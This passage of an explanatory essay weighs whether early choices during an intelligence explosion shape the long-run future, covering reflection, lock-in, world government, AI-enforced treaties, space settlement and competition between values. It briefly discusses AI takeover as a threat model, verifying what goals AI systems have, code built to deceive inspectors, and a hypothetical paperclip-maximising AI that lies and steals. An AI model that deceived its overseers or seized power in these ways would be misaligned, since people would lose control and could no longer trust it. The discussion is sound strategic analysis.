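The result also depends on what people want. Today most people give a roughly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good it does, so a better deal would not change how much they give. If private wants are quickly satisfied, a dictator might even fund more shared goods than a million people who cannot coordinate, because one person's wants take fewer resources to satisfy. Shared goods are also not always worth having. A large group might agree, for example, to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave most of space empty.

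The distribution of power could matter less if powerful people practised "evidential cooperation in large worlds", which means treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. Even a dictator who reasoned this way might fund shared goods, expecting countless others to do the same. But the dictator would have to accept the controversial theory of rational choice that this reasoning requires.

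Compromise therefore still depends on early steering. People would not have to agree on values, but someone would have to prevent extreme concentrations of power and serious threats, and build institutions that can enforce deals.

### Reflection still has to happen

The convergence view has a similar weakness, because reflection cannot correct anything if it never happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would seek it out. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, and people with superintelligent advisers may do the same. Extinction, an early lock-in or competition too strong for anyone to control would also prevent reflection from having any effect. So would ideas that spread easily and discourage further questions.

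Ord and MacAskill want humanity to have a "long reflection" before it makes irreversible choices. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI might soon do more of this thinking in a few years than people could do in a thousand. Without such reflection, it warns, settlers could spread today's moral errors across the galaxy, much as settlers a few centuries ago might have spread slavery. A reader replies that long chains of reasoning need regular checks against experience. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 100 steps has no errors only 37% of the time.

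Fast reflection may also be impossible because AI can speed up learning but not changes in a person's values, as Stefan Torges argues in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), also from Forethought. Suppose an AI predicts that, after enough thought, someone would come to value a certain crystal structure above everything else. Hearing this doesn't make them value it now. They could let an AI act on the prediction, but they would first have to choose between that AI and one that serves their present values, and the prediction doesn't determine which they should choose. Torges thinks reflection could take months instead of thousands of years only if people handed nearly all of it to AI, which would give the future to versions of themselves they might find very alien.

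But slow reflection is hard to protect. The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes Hanson's argument that many small local choices often add up within decades to changes that are too difficult to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war.

Even someone who is sure that reflection leads to the right values has reason to steer. If the conditions for reflection have a 50% chance of arising, and would certainly lead to the best possible future, raising that chance to 51% adds 1% of the value of the best possible future. Convergence mainly changes the aim of steering, from choosing the right values to keeping reflection possible.

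### When later events cancel early ones

People who expect the future never to settle can accept all this and still object that no such effort will have lasting effects. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) quantifies this objection by comparing two uses of $1 million. The first funds a public health programme that gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, which counts as 1 unit of value. The second reduces risks to civilisation's survival, such as new pathogens, and its benefits come more than 1,000 years from now.

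Later events can cancel the effect of the second grant. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation it saved, or another species might have built a civilisation anyway if humans had died out. If people start to settle space in 1,000 years, at t = 0, the expected value of the grant is

p × ∫₀ᵀ (vₑ + vₛ n(st)) e^(−rt) dt

- p is the increase in the chance that civilisation exists at t = 0. Tarsney uses a deliberately low 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
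- vₑ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, and vₛ is its yearly value around each settled star.
- n(st) is the number of stars within reach after t years, with settlers moving at speed s, a tenth of the speed of light.
- r is the expected number of cancelling events per year, so e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t.
- T is the time when the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years from now.

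If people never leave Earth, the vₛ term disappears and T falls to 500 million years. The grant beats the health programme when its value is above 1.

| Cancelling events (r) | Value if people settle space | Value if they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 per 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
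| 1 per million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 per 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The break-even rate is about one event per 7,400 years if people settle space, and one per 83 million years if they don't. The first column of values rises steeply because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so cutting the rate tenfold makes the grant up to 10,000 times as valuable.

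Uncertainty about r also makes a large difference. If r is equally likely to be one per 1,000 years or one per 100,000 years, the expected value is about 16,600, while the value at the average of the two rates is about 0.005. Nearly all the expected value comes from the possibility that the future is stable.

Even a small chance of stability can be enough. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one per million years, the grant is worth at least 47 units. But the chance that both conditions hold and the grant makes the difference is about one in 50 billion billion. Tarsney worries that relying on such tiny chances of enormous gains may be fanatical, and there is no agreed rule for when to ignore them.

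The worry shrinks if p is larger. Some cost estimates imply that $1 million reduces extinction risk by about one in ten million. With that figure, the grant is worth about 6 units even if people never leave Earth and a cancelling event occurs every century.

The most important question for early steering is whether changes in values last as long as changes in the chance of survival. Tarsney suspects they don't, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. Under the model, preventing extinction would then be worth more than improving values. But r could be much lower for a change in values if institutions enforced by AGI turn out to work. According to the table, reducing the rate of cancelling events from one per 1,000 years to one per 100,000 would make an otherwise similar change about 100 million times as valuable.

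### Does constant change erase early effects?

Endless change does not always wash effects out. Suppose some feature of society, such as the quality of its moral views, follows the rule

xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ + a random shock

A push of 1 today changes the expected value of x after n steps by aⁿ. If a is 0.99, x is slowly drawn back towards zero, and only about 0.00004 of the push remains after 1,000 steps. If a is exactly 1, x wanders unpredictably forever, but the push still raises its expected value by the full 1. Tarsney mentions this second case as a way to improve the far future without locking anything in. The wash-out objection therefore requires something that pulls society back or resets it, because unpredictability alone would not erase the push's expected effect.

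Civilisation might also last but keep moving between good and bad conditions, so that its expected value is close to zero. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* expects the future to be neutral because future people will be so different from us. Tarsney considers this worth investigating but thinks good and bad are unlikely to balance almost exactly. The fact that future people will be very different from us is not enough reason to expect such a balance.

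Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, but *Weak point in “most important century”* lists it among the weakest parts of a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history. Advanced technology could remove many causes of change, such as ageing and natural disasters. But Karnofsky thinks it is less likely to end competition between societies, since even a government with complete control at home can be attacked from outside. Competition might still end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the major powers divided up space by treaty, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

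Karnofsky argues that much of the case for the century's importance survives without lock-in, because this could be humanity's last chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to one run by something else. Events this century may also decide which of three broad outcomes follows: governments lock in what they choose, competition produces fairly predictable results, or the future stays open. In that case, this century matters a great deal even if the future stays open. People might have to keep it open deliberately, by preventing the other two outcomes.

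MacAskill's roulette wheel analogy in the Forethought essay illustrates that past change does not show that change will continue, but we still need a positive reason to expect it to stop. The main possible reasons are technologies that let rulers outlive their rivals or copy their own values exactly, and nobody has tested these for even a century.

### What a sceptic can say about AI takeover

Some people who think most effects fade over time make an exception for preventing extinction, because they think any civilisation is better than none, even if nobody can predict how good a surviving one will be. But that reasoning gives them no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover, which would probably replace one civilisation with another. If they can judge the AI civilisation to be worse, MacAskill sees no strong reason why they couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with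 one dominated by China.

They still have good reasons to prevent a takeover, since it could kill or disempower everyone alive today. They could also say that the difference between human and AI civilisations is much larger and easier to judge than the differences between human futures. For example, the AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation might contain no joy or suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that human futures may also differ enormously in value, but large differences are not always easy to predict.

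A sceptic could also argue that some early outcomes are more persistent than others. Humans who have lost power to superintelligent AI may never regain it, whereas a dominant country could later reform or decline. In Tarsney's terms, r may be very low for a takeover and much higher for most political changes. This is a reasonable position, but a sceptic who holds it has to give up the claim that only extinction has predictable long-run effects, and judge each proposed early choice separately by how easily later generations could reverse it.

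## Can competition be brought to an end?

An early choice will last only if rivals who ignore it cannot overtake the people who keep to it. Assadi describes three conditions that could protect such a choice. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Separate powers could coordinate well enough to keep to the same bans without one. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

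### A lower bound on the risk

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, it is at least as likely as the failure of all three:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither)

The vertical bar means "given". Assadi does not argue for particular numbers, but if, for example, each condition had a 50% chance of arising after the earlier ones failed, the lower bound would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. For the bound to fall below 1%, each condition would need a chance of about 79%. Dismissing the risk therefore requires quite confident beliefs about the future.

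The premise is strong. Someone who thinks unrestrained competition has only a 60% chance of producing an evolutionary future gets 7.5% from the same numbers. Such doubts are reasonable because competition can have more than one possible winner and selection against a small handicap is slow. But the true risk could also be well above the bound, because a condition can arise without permanently ending competition. A world government might not restrain competition, or it might fall. If it ruled for a million years and then broke up, it would have covered only 0.2% of the next 500 million years.

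The conditions may also fail together. If mutual distrust prevents a world government, it will probably prevent treaties too. If the chance that coordination fails is 80% rather than 50%, the bound in the example rises from 12.5% to 20%. All these figures assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. A 20% chance that either happens would lower the original 12.5% to 10%.

### Union and conquest

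Over the history of life, the largest units of organisation have grown from single cells to animals to social groups, and in human history from bands to empires to superpowers. Extrapolating this trend suggests that there will eventually be a single world government, but no state has ever ruled the whole world, so the same record also suggests that there will always be several. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to itself. It could be a democracy, a dictator or an AI.

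Countries might voluntarily create an authority that could end competition, but the international bodies they have set up so far generally cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot make the country stop. A new ideology might succeed where these bodies have not. Assadi points out that someone in 600 AD wondering which state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persians with the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam.

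Conquest is the more obvious danger in an intelligence explosion. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15%, roughly the American or Chinese share today, to 95%. If that country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach about 75%, which is still three times the output of all other countries combined.

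Even a country that far outgrew its rivals might not be able to dominate them. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. However, if only one nuclear power could reliably block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the others without outgrowing them.

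### How a lead grows

Ordinary growth does not make a small lead proportionally larger. Let x stand for a country's capability, and suppose that the leader starts at 1 and a follower at 0.9. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio stays at 1 to 0.9 forever. The result is different if growth feeds on itself more strongly, as in

dx/dt = x²

A country that is twice as capable now has twice the percentage growth rate.

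| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill relies on this general kind of growth to argue that even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage. The equation gives the leader infinite capability at t = 1, but real progress would run into physical limits before then.

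Measured in time, though, the lead never grows. The follower reaches every level exactly 0.11 units after the leader, so if the leader reaches the physical limits after nine months, the follower gets there after about ten. To make this enormous but brief lead permanent, the leader has to use that month to stop the follower, for instance by sabotage, by conquest or by seizing resources that the follower can't take back.

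The equation also assumes that each country builds only on its own progress. If both build on a shared stock of knowledge S, so that dx/dt = Sx for each, the ratio stays at 1 to 0.9 however fast S grows. Reality is closer to this case when knowledge spreads between the countries through published research, stolen models and researchers who change jobs, and further from it when secrecy limits that spread.

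### Who would pull ahead

Who gets the lead depends on which feedback loop drives the explosion. If software alone is enough, according to Forethought, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most AI chips and has the best algorithms, most likely the United States and possibly a single company. If progress also needs better chip technology, the United States depends on allies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which gives them some control. Mines, power stations and construction matter as well if progress needs many more factories. China and the Gulf states could do well in that case because they can expand industry quickly, and Forethought suggests that an explosion of this kind might favour authoritarian countries in general.

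The leading country could change during an intelligence explosion. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion multiplies effective compute by about a thousand and then slows down, after which further progress requires more chips and factories. An American company might be far ahead at that point but still need other countries' industry to go further. In a faster scenario, software alone multiplies effective compute by a million or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in building factories. The first leader then has a much better chance of staying ahead.

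Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes seriously the possibility that one country could outgrow the others through industry. In a podcast episode published in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), he and Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could use its strength in space to offset faster industrial growth in China. Their discussion suggests that a lead in software might do little to settle the competition.

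### Evidence from Anthropic and Huawei

METR found in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. This does not show that the company is pulling away, because METR did not measure its rivals, who may be accelerating just as much. Anthropic said it redacted much of the evidence because the material could speed up other developers. If so, part of its advantage is knowledge that others could copy, as in the equation with a shared stock.

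Large gains in one activity also translate into smaller gains in overall progress, which limits the lead they can produce. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold rise in code output would raise a researcher's overall productivity. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, a standard formula gives a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, and other assumptions give between 2.3 and 2.9. The true figure is lower if the new code is merely longer, and higher if AI also helps with other tasks. Progress speeds up by less than productivity does, for the reasons Cotra gives.

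The best evidence of a gap between countries concerns chips. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, covers one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. The research group estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028. In November 2026 the group estimated that the site had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

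Huawei's output of new chips lags much further behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so Huawei would catch up only slowly.

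These numbers suggest that the United States has the advantage in a software explosion. But they compare only single sites and single companies, and China has chips and data centres besides Huawei's. They are also weak evidence about who would lead in an industrial explosion. Several American developers have large amounts of computing power and compete with one another, so an American lead would not mean that one company leads. Present evidence therefore makes it plausible that one country will pull ahead, but gives much less support to the idea that one company will.

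### The first AGI project as a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how a large lead could turn into political power without anyone planning it. If alignment works, the first project to build AGI has to decide whom or what the AGI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board soon controls systems that might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and block rival projects. The board's members would decide whether to give this power away.

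Others would have to stop the project before it reached that stage. A private company is the easiest to stop, because its government can watch it and can send police or soldiers to take it over. No higher authority can take over a government's own project, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless that government shared its models. A group of governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop.

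Hadshar and MacAskill still prefer a group, because its members could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. They favour a coalition of democracies over a project that includes every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a project that broad. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

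They also argue, less convincingly, that most of the gain comes from moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people, because that is an increase of eight orders of magnitude and including the whole world adds only one or two more. Orders of magnitude are a good measure of the gain only if each tenfold increase adds about as much moral diversity as the last. People excluded from the coalition may have interests that nobody inside it shares.

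If each citizen of the coalition had one vote, a country could take control by creating digital citizens faster than the others, a problem that existing democracies don't have. If each country had one vote, small countries would have far too much power. Hadshar and MacAskill therefore suggest fixed voting weights based roughly on present size, though these could become badly unfair as populations change. They also want the whole arrangement to expire after some years, so that people can design a better one with the help of advanced AI.

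Forethought points to Intelsat as a precedent for this. Countries founded the organisation to own and run a global satellite communications system, and it brought the United States and its allies more than America could have gained alone. Intelsat's governance was also temporary at first, and its members renegotiated it. But unlike a satellite network, an AGI project might give its owners the means to refuse a renegotiation.

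Countries outside the coalition would have good reason to fear it, and might steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up or bomb its data centres. Hadshar and MacAskill want the project to share major benefits with these countries and reassure them that it will respect their sovereignty, though the reassurance would have to be credible.

### Treaties that AIs enforce

People sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries also agreed to stop using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But in both cases, nobody could use a temporary advantage to take over the world.

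Assadi explains the difficulty with an example. Two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the destruction by splitting whatever is in dispute 60 to 40. But the favoured country would then be stronger and could demand more later, so the other may prefer to fight now. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them cannot guarantee that it will keep it.

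An intelligence explosion makes commitment harder. Under dx/dt = x², a follower who negotiates at the start faces a rival 1.1 times as capable, but knows that the rival will soon be 12 times as capable. Any promise the leader makes has to hold after the leader no longer needs the follower's consent. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries deposit money that they lose if they break an environmental treaty, and Assadi notes that peace treaties could work the same way. But a deposit deters cheating only if it is worth more than the cheater would gain, and no deposit is worth as much as control of the world.

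AI might solve the problem more directly. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes a scheme in which two countries build all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty as well as their own governments. If the stronger country's leaders later order an attack that the treaty forbids, their own army will not carry it out. Their promise to keep the treaty is believable because they have given up the means of breaking it. Both sides have a reason to accept this, since it spares them a war or an arms race.

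For this to work, each side has to know how the other's AIs will act in situations that have never arisen. It also has to know that the model it inspected is the one that runs the other side's army, and that there is no second army. MacAskill thinks progress in reading AI systems' internal workings could make such checks possible in principle.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest shows how hard it is to trust shared machinery. It asked programmers for software that could help verify nuclear disarmament. A detector would measure an object and report only whether it was a warhead, so that no secrets leaked. Contestants had to write code that looked honest to expert judges but let a country get credit for dismantling fakes. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data the detector analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. Stricter programming languages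 might have blocked this trick, but a large neural network is much harder to read than a short program.

Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this because, if such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than people now learn from each other's brain scans. It is also unclear whether future technology will help honesty more than deception.

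Checking whether a computer exists is easier than checking what goals an AI has. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the Horinger site's capacity partly from satellite images and its cooling equipment. A treaty could therefore limit AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal bans backed by several kinds of verification. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

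They also warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective, and they would ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify. For example, if software became ten times as efficient every year, then after three years 81 H100 chips, which would fit in one room, could do the work that takes the whole Horinger site today. If the ban allowed this progress to continue, inspectors would soon have no sites large enough to inspect.

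### When to negotiate

Bargaining works best before one side can ignore the others, but governments may not take an intelligence explosion seriously until it is close. A proposal that Forethought published in January 2026 would therefore time negotiations for the start of the explosion. A panel of experts, using benchmarks and economic indicators, would decide when it had begun. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month at that point and holding a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

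The delegates would draft treaties on matters such as new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. They could extend the pause if they needed more time. At this stage, rivals could still threaten to withhold equipment, steal models or go to war, so the leader would have a reason to make a deal.

A leader that is only a month ahead, as in the example above, would lose its entire lead if it paused for a month while the follower continued. The proposal assumes a longer lead than this and an explosion that takes months or a few years. It would not help much if everything happened within weeks. It also has to address the commitment problem, because the United States might soon be strong enough to break the treaties it had signed. One suggested remedy is for the treaties to move further AI development into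 a joint project, which would at least give more than one country the means of enforcement.

### Defence and the first claim to the stars

Groups with strong enough defences would not have to agree on anything. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some people still live as hunter-gatherers. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but for a long time they could not reach the most remote islands, so distance protected the people there.

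Space might offer the same protection on a much larger scale. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever holds them first could keep them indefinitely. Owners might still trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. If systems went to whoever claimed them first, the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. An allocation based on a principle could last just as long, and so could the effects of any mistakes in that principle.

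Space settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival, including a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

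It is uncertain whether defenders would have the advantage. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith said he was surprised by how confidently people tell him that defenders would have it. A commenter under the transcript put the chance of this at about 80%. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, though at technological maturity there would be no new methods left to discover.

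Basic physics gives both defenders and attackers advantages. A defender can draw on a whole star's energy and spread out over billions of kilometres, while an attacker has to bring everything across light years. But a one-kilogram projectile at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of explosive. If it came from the nearest star, the light from its launch would reach the defender only about two weeks before the projectile. An attacker might therefore be able to destroy a settlement that it could never capture. It could use that ability to make threats, so the defender could not ignore its competitors.

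The expansion of the universe will eventually end competition between distant regions, because in tens of billions of years nothing will be able to travel from one group of galaxies to another. But competition before then could determine who lives in each group.

Even perfect defence would not prevent competition at the start. If early claims last forever, they are worth fighting over, so the prospect of strong defences later makes the first race more intense. People who stop to reflect might find that others have already claimed most of what was available. Whether defence protects different ways of life therefore depends on a fair division beforehand, which requires coordination or a government. Neither would have to last forever, because a treaty that held only until the division was complete could have permanent effects.

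The race might be decided close to Earth. In the November 2026 episode, Parrack and Davidson explain why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether America could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. The first country to build industry there would get scarce orbital positions, more chances to learn from its mistakes, and eventually materials it did not have to launch from Earth.

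Forethought's discussion includes a concrete way for one country to control the first division of space long before anyone reaches another star. It also shows why defence near Earth is a different problem, because rivals could jam or hack satellites, blind or damage them with ground-based lasers, or strike the launch sites. The United States plans to put missile interceptors in orbit under its Golden Dome programme. If they worked well enough to stop a nuclear retaliation, they would be the one-sided shield that makes conquest easier. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break nuclear deterrence but not use it. Rivals would have to decide whether to rely on that restraint, and Parrack and Davidson think this could shape a bargain between America and China even if no space race happens.

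### What control would cost

Coordination is easiest when competition leaves everyone worse off, as an arms race does, because every side then wants it to stop. In the talk, Carlsmith says it is harder with groups that have what he calls locust-like values. These groups value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, so they have no reason to sign a treaty against either. The others would have to prevent such groups from arising or keep them weak. That might require limits on reproduction, space travel, military power and technology, and rules about what kinds of minds people may create.

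Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The controllers might become tyrants. They might also be incompetent, like a monopoly that keeps better firms out of its market, and stop learning and experiment. They would also have to foresee conflicts within their own ranks, so it is uncertain whether their control would work.

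A world government would be especially hard to correct. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would have no free countries outside it to show people a better way of life. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might help it survive, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous. For this reason, Assadi thinks that promoting coordination between countries may be more promising than promoting a world government.

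How much of this risk is worth taking depends partly on how likely strong defence is. The commenter who put the chance at 80% concluded that leaving locust-like groups alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. If so, a world government with more than a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would be worse than leaving them alone, assuming the tyranny would be about as worthless as what it prevented. If strong defence had only a 30% chance, uncontrolled competition would lose about 70%, and much riskier forms of control could be justified. The commenter also mentioned that it might be possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, with very few resources, and that this danger would call for policing everywhere, even with strong defences.

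Carlsmith tentatively thinks the best futures require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves locust-like values, despite the dangers. This control can be limited. Democracies already restrain markets in particular ways without abolishing them, and a government that bans only a few things needs less power than one that directs all of life.

Less control could also be enough if it is applied at the right time. On Earth, a fast-growing group that starts out tiny needs many generations to catch up, so a government could find it late and still respond mildly. But once the group has launched ships at nearly the speed of light, nobody can overtake them. Inspecting launches from the solar system might therefore achieve more than watching everyone all the time, but it would give the inspectors enormous power.

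## Do good values compete on equal terms?

Controlling competition is dangerous, so how much control is justified depends on how good values would fare without it. People who want a happy and varied universe can leave their rivals alone and still keep their share if they can grow as fast as anyone else. But they might end up with almost nothing if their values slow them down even slightly.

### Copying a rival's strategy

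The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy, and so lose nothing by having those values. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if moving second, and the extra mark never hurts. In the comments on *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, one reader credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with bringing the term into debates about AI in 2019. Another traces it to their own 2017 post, which quoted Christiano, but thinks the idea originally came from him. The assumption implies that if people with good values start with 99% of the world's resources and an AI with alien goals has the other 1%, the people should still have about 99% at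 the end.

Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, factories and allies, so they behave identically until they have won all the resources they can. They differ only afterwards, when the utilitarian creates happiness and the AI makes paperclips.

Good values could compete on equal terms even if humans did none of the work. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it and from what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. He expects machines to outcompete people at almost every kind of labour, but human values could still compete if equally capable AIs acted on them. The assumption of equal terms could also fail after people have solved alignment,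 because acting on good values might slow an AI down even if giving it those values takes no extra resources.

Christiano defended a similar view earlier, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), arguing that selection favours patience, not selfishness. Suppose two investors start with the same wealth and earn the same returns, but one spends 1% of it each year and the other 3%. The patient investor is about 8 times as rich as the other after a century and about 700 million times as rich after 1,000 years. The gap is the same whether the patient investor is saving for a universe full of happy people or one full of copies of themselves.

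Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has mostly produced creatures that look after themselves and their families. Animals don't plan far ahead, so they need direct urges to eat and breed. Parents also can't choose their children's values. Charitable foundations have a similar problem, because they have to hire staff whose own values gradually change what the foundation does. AIs that plan ahead and can pass on their values exactly would have neither problem. One reader objects that the first such AIs might be too inefficient to survive against messier designs. Christiano replies that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. Such a victory might be possible during an intelligence explosion.

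Humanity could also lose ground to a more patient AI, because people want many things soon. If people hold 99% of resources but invest only a tenth of that for the long run, while the AI invests all of its 1%, their share of long-run investment is 9.9 / 10.9, or about 91%. This loss happens only once, and it is small only because people started so far ahead.

Helping others can be a continuing disadvantage. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson warns that people who put less weight on reproduction have to accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. Hanson's example is someone who builds a useful bridge. Suppose it costs the builder 2% of their wealth and makes everyone 5% richer. The builder ends up about 3% richer, but rivals who contributed nothing end up 5% richer.

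### Contests that agreement can fix

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two ways competition can go badly. Some contests, such as arms races and the polluting fish farms in *Meditations on Moloch*, leave everyone worse off, so an agreement can fix them if each side can trust the other to keep it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, partly because better technology may make promises easier to verify.

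Agreement can't fix a contest in which one side's values are a handicap, because the other side is winning and has no reason to stop. Being the first to hold back is also riskier than in an arms race, where a country's restraint may persuade its rival to do the same. If the rival likes the contest, the side that holds back loses ground. Carlsmith complains that *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate the two kinds of contest clearly enough, though they need different solutions.

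### Burning a galaxy for speed

His main example of the second problem is a group with locust-like values, which wants growth for its own sake. Such a group might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would gladly sign a treaty against this practice, but the locust-like group would refuse.

Carl Shulman's earlier *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) also used locusts, but reached a more hopeful conclusion. Its "Locusts" compete with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives. A spacecraft that builds copies of itself must already carry an enormous amount of technical information. Adding an instruction to create happy lives at the end, or to obey later orders from home, might increase that amount by one part in a billion and slow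 the craft by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be only a hundredth of a light year behind.

The two essays differ mainly in the size of the handicap. To see how much that matters, suppose both groups set out for the same distant galaxy, and the Eudaimonians start 10 light years closer to it. If the Locusts are faster by a fraction ε, the Eudaimonians arrive first only if their journey is shorter than 10/ε light years.

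| Locusts' speed advantage (ε) | Distance at which they catch up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 light years |
| One in a million | 10 million light years |
| One in a billion | 10 billion light years |
| One in a trillion | 10 trillion light years |

Shulman points out that the expansion of space puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach. A speed advantage of one in a trillion therefore never has time to matter, while a 1% advantage is enough to overtake within the Milky Way and win almost everything beyond it. To matter, the advantage must exceed about one in a billion if the slower side has a head start of 10 light years, or about one in 10,000 if the head start is a million light years. Carlsmith offers his 1% as an illustration and says he is no expert on the physics, and nobody has yet shown whether the speeds of real spacecraft would differ by enough to matter.

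The Eudaimonians could also burn galaxies to keep up. Shulman thinks they would do so at first and stop near the end, because there is no point in burning the last galaxies within reach. The share they save depends on the number of stops. If ships reach the edge in ten equal hops, the last hop covers 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the total volume. If they need a thousand hops, it covers 0.3%. If they can fly directly to every galaxy, as MacAskill expects, there is nothing to burn on the way and the locusts lose this advantage.

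Hanson accepted Shulman's argument, provided the Eudaimonians are patient enough to compete as hard as anyone until the race is over, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a spacecraft than to find a person who has it. Another reader noted that the winners would still have to defend what they had claimed.

### Other handicaps

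Most rivals will not be locusts, but Carlsmith lists several other disadvantages that good values might have. The most familiar is moral constraint, because a paperclip maximiser will lie and steal whenever that helps and a good agent won't. The most effective strategy might also require suffering or tyranny, which a good agent considers bad in themselves. People often reply that free societies have outcompeted dictatorships. Carlsmith considers this evidence thin, because it covers only a century or so and many possible political systems have never been tried. The evidence also comes from a period when economies depended on willing human workers.

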